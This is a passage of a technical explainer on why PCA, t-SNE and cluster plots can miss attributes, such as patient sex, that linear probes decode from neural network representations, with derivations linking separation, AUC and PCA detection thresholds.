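# Detecting weak attribute encodings in learned representations beyond visual inspection

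## What does it mean for a representation to encode an attribute?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. Those numbers may carry information about a property the network was not asked to report, such as the sex of the patient in an X-ray or the hospital that took the image. Researchers often check for this by compressing the numbers to two dimensions, plotting each input as a point coloured by the property, and looking for groups. Finding no groups is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) found no pattern by sex in such a plot for MedImageInsight, a model that matches medical images with text. A simple linear classifier on the same numbers predicted sex with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

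The question comes up often in fairness audits. A disease detector that can tell a patient's race or sex from an X-ray might rely on correlations in old hospital records. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* because their detector was worse at finding pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients on one of two datasets. The question also comes up in research on shortcut learning, where a model gets the right answer from the wrong cue. A chest drain is a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model can find many collapsed lungs by finding drains. Five of the six models that Sourget and colleagues tested did better on images with drains than on images without.

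*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model's internal state differs when its answer is false. A linear classifier on the middle layers of two open models detected hallucinations with a score of about 0.91. A two-dimensional plot also clearly separates hallucinations from other answers, so visual inspection does sometimes work. In all of these cases, the presence of information in a representation does not show that the network uses it.

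### Representations, attributes and encoding

Glocker and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, an image network, to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Its layers transform the image in sequence, and the penultimate layer outputs 1,024 numbers. For each condition, the final layer computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers. The 1,024 numbers are the network's *representation* of the X-ray at that layer. Other layers have representations too, usually of different sizes. None of the 1,024 numbers has a predefined meaning, so one can't look up the patient's sex at a particular position in the list.

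An *attribute* is a labelled property of the input or its source, such as sex, age group, or camera model. The label comes from outside the network, for example from a hospital record or an image file's metadata.

Now sort the vectors by sex. The women's X-rays form one cloud of points in a space of 1,024 dimensions and the men's form another. If the two clouds have exactly the same distribution, knowing the vector is no help in guessing the sex. If they differ in any way, it is some help, and the representation *encodes* the attribute. In symbols, with $h$ for the vector and $a$ for a two-valued attribute, the condition is

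$$p(h \mid a=0) \neq p(h \mid a=1).$$

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the same idea using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label.

This definition is easy to meet, because even a tiny difference in the clouds' means, spread or shape is enough. The difference need not come from training. Glocker's team passed X-rays through a DenseNet-121 with random weights, and a classifier on the output still recovered race with scores between 0.67 and 0.75. Whether an attribute is encoded also depends on which inputs one collects. Black patients in one of their datasets are on average five to eight years younger than the other patients, so a vector that carries information about age will also carry a little about race. Under the definition above, that counts as an encoding of race, even if race itself does not affect the numbers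 in the vector.

### Two plots and a classifier

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A PCA plot shows each point's position along two of these directions, usually the first two. t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) has no fixed axes. It moves points in a plane until those that were near neighbours in the original space are, as far as possible, near neighbours in the plane. Neither method uses the attribute, which the researcher adds afterwards by colouring the points.

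A *probe* tests whether an attribute can be predicted from a representation. The researcher freezes the network, collects representations with their labels, trains a classifier on some of them and scores it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each of the 1,024 numbers in the representation a weight and adds up the results, as the network's own final layer does. Glocker and colleagues replaced that final layer with a new one trained to predict sex or race, and kept the earlier layers fixed. Sourget and colleagues used a linear probe, a small neural network and a classifier that takes a vote among the nearest labelled points. They also kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data, since a probe could otherwise score well by matching test images to patients in its training data.

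The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a probe that scores people on being female, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) explain in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* that a random signal has an AUC of 0.5, a perfectly discriminable one has an AUC of 1, and the measure is insensitive to how common each class is. This matters in one of Glocker's X-ray datasets, where 78% of the scans come from White patients. A probe that always answered "White" would be right 78% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

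### The separation between two groups

It helps to have a measure of how far apart two groups are that does not depend on any particular probe. With a single number this is easy. If the number averages 0.5 for women and 0.3 for men, and scatters with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each sex, then the means are half a standard deviation apart. The *separation* δ extends this to vectors:

$$\delta = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mu_1-\mu_0)}$$

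Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean vectors of the two groups, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups, which describes how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The quantity δ is called the Mahalanobis distance.

If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the best possible classifier is linear and δ alone fixes its AUC. The formula, which *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* derives in a slightly more general setting, is

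$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A δ of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.64, a δ of 1 gives 0.76 and a δ of 2 gives 0.92. To reach 0.98, as the probe for sex did, δ has to be about 2.9.

A δ that large can come from small differences in many numbers. Spread evenly over 1,024 uncorrelated numbers, it comes to 0.09 standard deviations on each, and a classifier using only one of them would have an AUC of about 0.53. *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, a study of sex differences in personality, similarly argues that the average difference on single traits, typically around 0.2 standard deviations, greatly understates how far apart the two groups are across all the traits together. The numbers in real representations are correlated, so the calculation for 1,024 numbers is only a guide, but Sourget and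 colleagues found that the differences between the average vectors of patient groups were small and spread over many dimensions.

Correlations can change δ a great deal. Suppose two numbers each have a within-group standard deviation of 1, and women average 0.5 higher than men on the first and 0.5 lower on the second. If the numbers are uncorrelated within each sex, δ is 0.71 and the best AUC is 0.69. If their correlation within each sex is 0.9, the difference between the two numbers varies little among women or among men, but its average is still 1 higher for women. δ rises to 2.24 and the best AUC to 0.94, even though neither group's averages have changed.

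δ has one serious limit, which is that it compares means. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) illustrates the trouble with points that fall into four clean clusters (blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles) in an arrangement where a linear probe gets one attribute right every time and colour only half the time. Put the two blue clusters at opposite corners of a square and the two red ones at the other corners, and both colours have the same mean. δ is then zero, yet a classifier that can draw a curved boundary makes no mistakes at all.

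### Two senses of "weak"

In the example with two numbers, sex accounts for about 6% of the total variance if the groups are the same size, whether or not the numbers are correlated. So an attribute's share of the variance is different from how accurately it can be decoded, and an encoding can be weak by either measure.

An encoding is *weak in variance* if it makes up little of the representation's total variance, however well a probe can decode the attribute. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two binary attributes of its input, one an easy linear function and the other a highly nonlinear one. It computed both perfectly on new data. In the penultimate layer, the easy attribute explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The leading principal components show obvious clusters for the easy attribute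 and no clear trace of the hard one, even though the network's linear final layer decodes the hard one from the same vectors without error.

Something similar happens in large pretrained models. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew cartoon scenes in which they controlled the position of every person and animal, and passed them through DINOv3, a pretrained vision model. Linear probes recovered the positions well, explaining 88% of their variance on average, but all twelve position coordinates together explained only 18% of the variance in the representation. From the smallest to the largest of the three DINOv3 models they tested, the share of position variance explained by the probes rose from 85.5% to 91.4%, while the share of representation variance explained by the positions fell from 25.7% to 16.9%.

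An encoding is *weak in separability* if even the best classifier predicts the attribute only somewhat better than chance. Parker and colleagues use "weak signal" in this sense for gene-expression data, defining signal strength as how well an optimal classifier can do. Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) give a probable example from language models in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*. They trained a small neural network to tell ambiguous image captions from unambiguous ones using vectors from BERT. With vectors from one layer, it was right 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only which words each caption contained reached 66%, so the captions contain more information about ambiguity than the probe extracted from BERT. Either the vectors have lost some of that information, or about 900 captions were too few for the probe to find it.

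Plots miss both kinds of weak encoding, for different reasons. When an encoding is weak in variance, a direction that separates the groups may well exist, but PCA's two axes capture whatever varies more, and t-SNE places points near neighbours that resemble them mostly in other respects. A different projection might show the groups clearly. No projection can do that when the encoding is weak in separability. If the BERT captions formed two normal groups and the highest possible accuracy were 58%, δ would be about 0.4, and the two bell curves would share 84% of their area even along the axis that best separates them.

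The literature tends to use "weak" for both low variance and low separability. Lampinen and colleagues mean variance when they describe features that a network represents "more weakly", while Bhattacharya and colleagues call their ambiguity probe "very weak" because it barely beats chance and does no better than counting words. A suitable probe can accurately decode an attribute that is weak only in variance, but if the attribute is weak in separability, every probe will score low and the main task is to show that the score is above chance. A low score from a single probe does not show which case applies. On MedCLIP, another of the chest X-ray models, the linear probe for sex had an AUC of 0.59, while a small neural network on the same vectors had 0.94.

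## How does a visible cluster differ from a statistical dependence?

A cluster is a dense region of points with sparser space around it. Finding one takes no labels. Kim, Telea and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction*, define clusters as sets of unlabelled points that resemble each other and differ from other sets. If an attribute has two equally common labels, the density of all the points together is

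$$p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(h \mid a=0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(h \mid a=1).$$

A cluster is a feature of the overall distribution of the vectors, while an encoding is a difference between the distributions for the two label values. Randomly shuffling the labels among the vectors leaves every cluster in place but removes any dependence between vector and label.

Changing how distance is measured can also create or remove clusters without changing the statistical dependence. For example, if a variable's values fall into two clumps, replacing each value with its rank spaces them evenly and removes the gap, but the ranks predict the label exactly as well as the original values did. Kim and colleagues point out that a dataset has no uniquely correct clustering, because the result depends on the algorithm and its settings.

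### Clusters with and without dependence

Suppose a hospital uses one X-ray machine for children and another for adults, and the images form two clusters in a network's representation, one for each machine. If the points are coloured by age group, each cluster has its own colour, so the representation depends on age group. If they are coloured by whether the patient was born on an odd or an even day of the month, the colours are evenly mixed in both clusters, so the representation does not depend on that attribute. If the adults' images alone form a single cloud, there are no visible clusters, and odd and even birth days are still evenly mixed. The representation of these adults may still encode sex, for example if the women's points lie slightly to one side of the men's.

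Height and weight depend on sex but don't form separate clusters for men and women. In *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019) plotted both for 400 men and women and judged that the points looked more like one normal distribution than two. DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters by linking neighbours in dense regions, put all but two of the people in a single cluster. Height and weight still predict sex well. Zhang and colleagues also used another algorithm, k-means, to split the points into two groups without using the labels. The agreement score they report implies that the groups matched sex for about 88% of people, assuming groups of equal size.

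Clusters also don't always match labels. Zhang and colleagues examined wrist-worn motion sensor readings from volunteers walking up or down stairs. The readings for walking down fell into roughly two dense regions, one of which overlapped with the readings for walking up.

### How far apart must two groups be to leave a gap?

The normal model gives an exact answer. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and that their separation is δ. The best classifier reduces each vector to a single score. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the scores of the two groups have means δ apart. The difference between a random score from one group and a random score from the other has mean δ and standard deviation √2, hence the AUC of Φ(δ/√2) given in the previous section. For accuracy, the best cut-off lies halfway between the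 means, at a distance of δ/2 from each:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

*Estimating Fisher discriminant error in a linear integrator model*, a paper on the activity of groups of neurons, derives this formula as an error rate.

Now remove the labels and look at the density of all the scores together. With the midpoint at zero and φ for the standard normal density, it is

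$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(x-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(x+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right), \qquad f''(0) = \left(\tfrac{\delta^2}{4}-1\right)\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

The second derivative at the midpoint is negative when δ is below 2, so the midpoint is the top of a single peak. A dip between two peaks appears only when δ is above 2. The same threshold holds in the full space of the vectors, because the groups differ in only one direction after rescaling makes the covariance within each group the identity matrix.

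| δ | Best AUC | Best accuracy | Density of all points along the best axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | one peak |
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% | one peak |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% | one peak, flat at the top |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 93% | two peaks; the dip is 69% as high as the peaks |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98% | two peaks; the dip is 27% as high as the peaks |

So a probe can reach an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84% on a representation with no gap anywhere. The linear probe for sex on MedImageInsight has an AUC of 0.98. At that value the normal model gives two peaks, but the valley between them is still more than two-thirds as high as the peaks. This is the view along the best possible axis, and plots along other directions show less separation.

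Groups of unequal size need to be further apart to produce two peaks. If two normal groups make up 78% and 22% of the points, the same proportions as scans of White patients and of all others in one of Glocker and colleagues' datasets, the smaller group adds a second peak only when δ exceeds about 2.9. At that separation, the AUC is already 0.98.

Real representations need not be normal, and with other shapes, classes can be perfectly separable with no gap between them. If points evenly fill a square, blue in the left half and red in the right, a vertical line separates the colours perfectly and the AUC is 1, but there is no gap. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, describe such classes as separable but adjacent. A high probe score is therefore no evidence of clusters either. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation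 Datasets*, make this objection to using classifiers to judge whether labels match clusters, since a classifier can hardly tell two adjacent classes in one cluster from two classes in distant clusters.

### An encoding spread over 768 dimensions

Many language and vision models use vectors of 768 numbers. Suppose that within each group these numbers are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two group means differ by 0.05 on every one of them. The separation is

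$$\delta = \sqrt{768 \times 0.05^2} = 1.39,$$

so the best AUC is Φ(0.98) = 0.84 and the best accuracy is Φ(0.69) = 76%. The classifier that achieves this simply adds up all the numbers. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* gives the formula for the whole trade-off between hits and false alarms: if the cut-off wrongly flags a share $p$ of one group, it correctly flags a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\delta)$ of the other. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this classifier would find 54% of the group it is looking for.

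Each of the 768 numbers has a δ of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.51. Any two together have a δ of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.52. Even the best axis would show no gap, because its δ of 1.39 is well below the 2 needed for one.

The *silhouette score*, a common numerical stand-in for looking at a plot, does no better here. For a point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points with its own label, and $b_i$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other label. Its silhouette is

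$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score is the average over all points. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025), which uses the silhouette to measure how well labels separate in a plot, reads a value near 1 as a point that fits in its own label's cluster, a value near 0 as a point on a boundary, and a value near -1 as a failure to separate the labels.

In the 768-dimensional example, the average squared distance between two points with the same label is 2 × 768 = 1,536. For two points with different labels it is 1,536 + δ², or 1,537.9. The typical distances are therefore 39.19 and 39.22, and individual distances scatter around these values with a standard deviation of about 1. Dividing the difference by the distance gives a silhouette score of

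$$\frac{\sqrt{2d+\delta^2}-\sqrt{2d}}{\sqrt{2d+\delta^2}} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{4d} = 0.0006,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. About a quarter of the points are even slightly closer, on average, to the other group than to their own. Raising δ to 2.9, and with it the AUC to 0.98, would lift the score only to 0.003.

The same quantity, δ²/4d, is roughly the share of the total variance that the attribute accounts for, here 0.06%. When the difference between groups is small compared with the overall spread of the points and the points vary in many directions, the silhouette mostly measures this share and is a poor guide to how well a probe can decode the attribute.

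A high silhouette score doesn't guarantee a visible gap between groups. In Zhang and colleagues' height and weight data, the sexes had a silhouette score of 0.43. K-means split the same data into two halves that scored 0.53, although the researchers saw only one cluster. Scores are also hard to compare between a plot and the original vectors. In *Classes are not Clusters*, Jeon and colleagues explain that average distances grow with the number of dimensions while their variance stays about constant, and prove that the silhouette doesn't correct for this.

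### What colouring adds to a plot

A plot without colours shows only the pooled density, so the viewer can look only for clusters. Colouring the points by group lets the viewer compare the groups as well. For example, a plot of height against weight, coloured by sex, shows men mostly towards the tall and heavy end, even though the cloud of points has no gap. The viewer can see this dependence between sex and body size without any algorithm.

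Visualisation researchers treat class separation and visible clustering as separate tasks. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) distinguishes measures of how well classes separate in colour-coded scatterplots from measures of clusters in single-colour plots. For single-colour plots, the 2025 paper by Jeon and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which 34 people looked at plots of two normally distributed groups. Each plot's score was the share of people who saw more than one cluster. This score can't measure how well a label could be predicted, because the participants never saw the labels.

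Someone who colours a plot by sex but looks only for separate clusters therefore ignores most of the information the colours add. A shift in the centre of one colour's points, or a region where one colour is more common, is also evidence of an encoding.

But colours show a difference only in the two dimensions on the page. In a plot of two of the 768 numbers from the example, with 500 points per group, the true centres of the groups are 0.07 standard deviations apart. Chance alone would put the sample centres of two identical groups about 0.08 apart. The viewer would have no reason to see a pattern, but the probe, if trained on enough examples, would still have an AUC of 0.84 on new data.

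A PCA plot uses directions of large variance instead of two of the original numbers. That helps in this idealised example. The direction that separates the groups has a pooled variance of 1.48 and every other direction has a variance of 1, so PCA can find the separating direction given enough points. Real representations usually have other directions that vary much more than the one that separates the groups.

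### Class labels that do not form clusters

The same distinction arises in research on how to grade visualisation methods such as PCA and t-SNE. A common approach is to plot a dataset with class labels and grade the method by how neatly the classes form clusters in the plot. Jeon and colleagues argue in *Classes are not Clusters* that this assumes the classes form clusters in the original data. If two classes overlap in that data, a plot that wrongly separates them gets a better grade than an accurate one.

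Their alternative compares the plot with the original data. For every pair of classes, they measure how well the two classes form separate clusters, once in the original space and once in the plot. If separation is lower in the plot, the Label-Trustworthiness score falls. If it is higher, the Label-Continuity score falls. They tested the scores by damaging plots or data in controlled ways, for example by moving groups of points on top of each other. Label-Trustworthiness fell when the plot hid separation in the data, and Label-Continuity fell when the plot exaggerated it. The silhouette score, computed on the plot alone, did not detect the exaggeration.

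One of these tests shows that distance and decodability can behave very differently. The researchers built six ball-shaped classes in 100 dimensions and moved the balls towards a common centre, but kept a plot in which the classes stayed apart. They calculated Label-Continuity in two ways. The version based on the distances between class centres and the spread of each class began to fall first. The version that checks only whether each point is nearer to its own class's centre than to the other class's fell just before the balls overlapped completely.

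In high dimensions, a classifier can separate two groups before they form visible clusters. Points that evenly fill a ball in 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of only about a tenth of its radius along any one direction. If two such balls have centres half a radius apart, a flat boundary between them classifies about 99% of the points correctly, yet the typical distance between points in different balls is only 6% greater than between points in the same ball.

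Jeon and colleagues also measured the overlap between classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of ten kinds of clothing, on a scale where 1 means that the items lie nearer to the centre of their own class than to the other's. Pullovers and ankle boots scored 0.98, compared with 0.37 for pullovers and shirts and 0.41 for coats and shirts. Pullovers, shirts and coats overlapped in every t-SNE plot they made, and in this case the plots were accurate. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish good visual separation from high visual separation, because a good plot shouldn't show clear clusters if the data contain none.

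Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, investigate why expected groups are missing from a plot. t-SNE and UMAP, a related method, both work in two stages. They build a network of weighted links between similar points, then draw the points on the page to fit those links. Van der Hoorn and colleagues measure how well the network groups the labels before anything is drawn. *Precision* is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with its own label. *Recall* is the share of the other points with its label that it links to, and a looser version doesn't penalise missing links between points that are already connected through others of the same label. If the plot doesn't show groups that are present in the network, they were lost in the drawing stage, but that stage can't be expected to produce groups that the network lacks.

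They applied this to a dataset of human activities with 735 examples, 561 dimensions and six labels. In the network that UMAP builds with its default settings, one activity had a precision of 97%. The other five were linked in two mixed groups, one of two activities and one of three, so there appeared to be about three clusters. The plot looked much the same. When the researchers replaced the labels with three clusters fitted to the original data, precision rose considerably, but recall fell because larger groups need more links.

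In another dataset, clusters were missing partly because of t-SNE's settings. The dataset contained 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from a brain, each belonging to one of eight bundles, and t-SNE with its default settings broke the bundles into fragments. The default *perplexity*, which controls roughly how many neighbours t-SNE considers for each point, was 30. In a search over perplexity values, 606 best balanced precision and recall. One bundle needed a perplexity of about 1,331 to become fully connected, but some of the other bundles then began to merge.

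Precision and recall help explain a plot, but they can't replace a probe. Both depend on which points are near neighbours, and an encoding that accounts for little of the variance barely changes this. In the 768-dimensional example with 1,000 points per group, about 52% of a point's 15 nearest neighbours would share its label, compared with 50% if the labels were random. One could correctly predict from precision that the plot would show no visible groups, even though the best classifier has an AUC of 0.84.

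## Why can PCA leave an encoded attribute out of the plot?

A PCA plot shows two directions out of hundreds or thousands, chosen for their variance. An attribute can be missing from the plot because the data vary more along other directions than along the one that separates the groups, in which case more data would not help. It can also be missing because there are too few points for PCA to find the separating direction, even when that direction has the largest true variance.

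### Variance within and between groups

Let Σ be the covariance within each group, as in the formula for δ, and let Δ be the difference between the two group means. If one group makes up a share $p$ of the points, its mean lies $(1-p)\Delta$ from the overall mean, and the other group's mean lies $p\Delta$ away on the opposite side. The covariance of all the points together is therefore

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma + p(1-p)^2\Delta\Delta^\top + (1-p)p^2\Delta\Delta^\top = \Sigma + p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

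Along a direction $w$ of length 1, the variance is

$$w^\top\Sigma_{\text{total}}\,w = w^\top\Sigma w + p(1-p)(w^\top\Delta)^2.$$

PCA finds the direction $w$ that maximizes this sum. A linear classifier works best along a direction with a large ratio $(w^\top\Delta)^2 / w^\top\Sigma w$, which is the squared separation along $w$. This ratio reaches its maximum, δ², in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. High variance within the groups along a direction increases the sum but reduces the ratio.

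Writing $\delta_w$ for the separation along $w$ turns the sum into

$$w^\top\Sigma w\,\bigl(1 + p(1-p)\,\delta_w^2\bigr).$$

With two groups of equal size, a separation of 2 within-group standard deviations doubles the variance along a direction, and a separation of 2.9, enough for an AUC of 0.98, roughly triples it. PCA still ranks a direction higher if it has more than about three times as much variance within the groups, even if the groups do not differ along it. If only 1% of the points belong to one group, a separation of 2.9 raises the variance by just 8%.

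In the earlier example, two numbers had a correlation of 0.9 and the best AUC was 0.94. The first principal component is the sum of the two numbers, with its weights scaled to length 1, and has a variance of 1.9. The differences between the sexes cancel in the sum, so its AUC is 0.5. The second component has a variance of 0.225 and contains everything that separates the sexes.

PCA also depends on units, whereas δ does not. Multiplying one number in the representation by 10 makes its variance 100 times as large, so the leading components turn towards it. A classifier can divide its weight on that number by 10 and make the same predictions as before.

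### A clear split in the third direction

Consider a representation with three uncorrelated numbers. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and neither depends on the attribute. On the third, the two groups have means of −0.3 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. If the groups are the same size, the variance of the third number is

$$0.1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.6^2 = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10,$$

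or about 0.1% of the total. The separation is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the best classifier has an AUC above 0.9999 and is right 99.9% of the time.

A plot of the first two components omits the third number. The plot accounts for 99.9% of the variance, which might reassure a researcher, but the third number separates the data into two distinct clusters. On a histogram of that number, the dip between the two peaks would be only 2% as high as the peaks. The attribute adds very little variance even though it separates the clusters very clearly. Collecting more points would not bring it into the plot, because PCA has already ranked the directions correctly by variance.

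Without the second number, the attribute would become the second component, but the plot still might not show it. If both axes had the same scale, the points would spread over about 40 units horizontally and the two groups would be 0.6 apart vertically, so all the points would look like a single line. Plotting software that stretches each axis to fill the page would show the two groups clearly.

### Coordinates with very large variance

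A few coordinates on a much larger scale than the rest can determine both axes of the plot. This is a particular concern with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because a few of their coordinates can be many times larger than the others. If two of the 768 numbers in the previous section's representation had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 1, they would make up 70% of the total variance, and the first two principal components would be almost exactly those two numbers. The other 766 would still give an AUC of 0.84 but would barely affect the plot.

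A coordinate can dominate a PCA axis when its value varies widely across inputs, for example when it is 500 for some and near zero for others. A large value alone isn't enough, because PCA subtracts each coordinate's mean, so a coordinate that is close to 500 for every input contributes almost nothing.

Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation before running PCA solves the problem when the variance belongs to individual coordinates, but not when it lies along a direction that combines many of them. For example, if all 768 coordinates have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, one direction still has a variance of 231, or 30% of the total.

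### Too few points to find the direction

With limited data, PCA can also rank the directions incorrectly. If 1,024 uncorrelated numbers each have a true variance of 1, every direction has the same true variance. But in a sample of 3,000 points, some directions will vary more than others by chance, and PCA picks out the most extreme ones. For large samples with $d$ dimensions, $n$ points and $\gamma = d/n$, *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) gives the range of the sample components' variances as $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, which here is 0.17 to 2.51.

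In Johnstone's *spiked covariance model*, the variance is the same in every direction (*isotropic* noise) except one, the spike, which has a larger variance λ. If two groups of equal size are each normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction, the spike is the direction between their means, and the decomposition above gives λ = 1 + δ²/4. With unlimited data, the spike would always be the first principal component.

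With limited data, it is the first component only if the spike is strong enough. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché located the threshold for complex-valued normal data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*: the largest sample variance stands out from the rest only if λ exceeds $1+\sqrt{\gamma}$. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, studied real-valued normal data and described a similar transition for the directions of the components. Below the threshold, as Johnstone and Paul put it, the first sample component "gives no information" about the true direction. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) applies the same transition to mixtures of normal groups. For two equal groups, PCA therefore needs

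$$\frac{\delta^2}{4} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 1,024 dimensions and 3,000 points, δ has to be above about 1.53 for PCA to reveal the attribute. At that separation the best classifier has an AUC of 0.86, so PCA can completely miss an attribute that a classifier could detect nearly that well. This can happen because noise alone produces variances from 0.17 to 2.51, and at a δ of 1.5 the true variance along the separating direction is 1.56, well inside that range.

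Above the threshold, the first component points only partly in the right direction. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine of the angle between the sample component and the true one as

$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{1-\gamma/(\lambda-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\lambda-1)}.$$

Because the noise is the same in every direction, the separation along the first component is δ multiplied by the cosine. The results for 1,024 dimensions and 3,000 points are:

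| δ | Best AUC | Squared cosine | AUC along the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

A probe trained on the same 3,000 points would do far better near the threshold because it uses the labels. At a δ of 1.5, using the difference between the two sample means as the weights would give an AUC of about 0.80.

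The formulas describe the limit as $d$ and $n$ both grow, so in a real sample the change at the threshold is less abrupt. According to Johnstone and Paul, the width of the transition is proportional to $n^{-1/3}$. For 3,000 points, $n^{-1/3}$ is about 0.07, compared with a threshold of 0.58 for δ²/4. They also review work showing that the results hold for many non-normal distributions, provided extreme values are not too common.

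Rearranging the inequality shows that PCA needs $n > 16d/\delta^4$ points. For the 768-dimensional example with a δ of 1.39, that is about 3,300. Weaker encodings require many more points. With the same number of dimensions, a δ of 1 requires about 12,300 and a δ of 0.5 almost 200,000.

Unequal group sizes make it even harder for PCA to reveal the attribute, because $p(1-p)\delta^2$ replaces δ²/4. With the 78% to 22% split from the X-ray data, 1,024 dimensions and 3,000 points, δ would have to exceed 1.85, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.90. If the smaller group made up only 5% of the points, δ would have to exceed 3.5, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.99.

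### Could another method without labels do better?

For two groups in this model, no algorithm can sort points into their groups better than chance without labels below PCA's threshold, however much computing time it has. Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016) reach this conclusion in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*. They assume equally common normal groups with isotropic noise, and let the algorithm know the number of groups and the strength of the signal. They use methods from statistical physics that they call exact but not rigorous, though they point to proofs of closely related results.

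*Sparse PCA* (2024) describes a similar limit for finding the spike's direction. If the spike is below the threshold and equally likely to point anywhere, no method can estimate its direction better than guessing. Knowing something about the direction in advance can make a better estimate possible. For example, if only a few of the 1,024 numbers differ between the groups, a method can search only sparse directions, which leaves fewer possibilities.

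Lesieur and colleagues found that when $n$ points in $d$ dimensions fall into more than $4+2\sqrt{n/d}$ groups, there is a range of separations in which the points contain enough information to recover the groups but known efficient algorithms fail. For 3,000 points in 1,024 dimensions, that happens with eight groups or more. If a dataset of that size came from eight hospitals, their differences could be recoverable in principle without labels, yet too weak for PCA to find.

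Researchers can also get a hint that an extra direction exists without finding it. Johnstone and Paul describe a test that uses all the sample variances together and does better than chance even below the threshold. The test doesn't identify the direction, so a researcher can't use it to decide how to draw the plot or to learn whether the direction is related to sex or hospital.

### Noise that differs between directions

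Real representations do not have isotropic noise, which in one respect makes an attribute harder to detect with PCA than in the model. When the noise is isotropic, any difference between the groups makes the separating direction the one with the largest true variance, so PCA will find it given enough data. In a real network, directions that reflect other properties of the input may vary more. If at least two do, a two-dimensional PCA plot will show those directions instead, however much data there is.

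The model can also overstate how much PCA misses. If 100 of 1,024 directions have a variance of 1 and the rest hardly vary, the noise effectively has 100 dimensions. With 3,000 points, a group difference within those 100 directions then needs a δ of only 0.85 to pass the threshold, so PCA would miss attributes with a best AUC of up to 0.73 instead of 0.86. But a difference in one of the nearly constant directions would stay out of the plot at almost any δ, as in the example with three numbers.

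Johnstone and Paul call the model with unequal noise the *generalized* spiked model. It also has a transition, but where the transition occurs depends on the variances of the other directions. So 1.53 is a benchmark for how much PCA can miss under simple conditions, not a cut-off for a real network.

### Easy and hard features in trained networks

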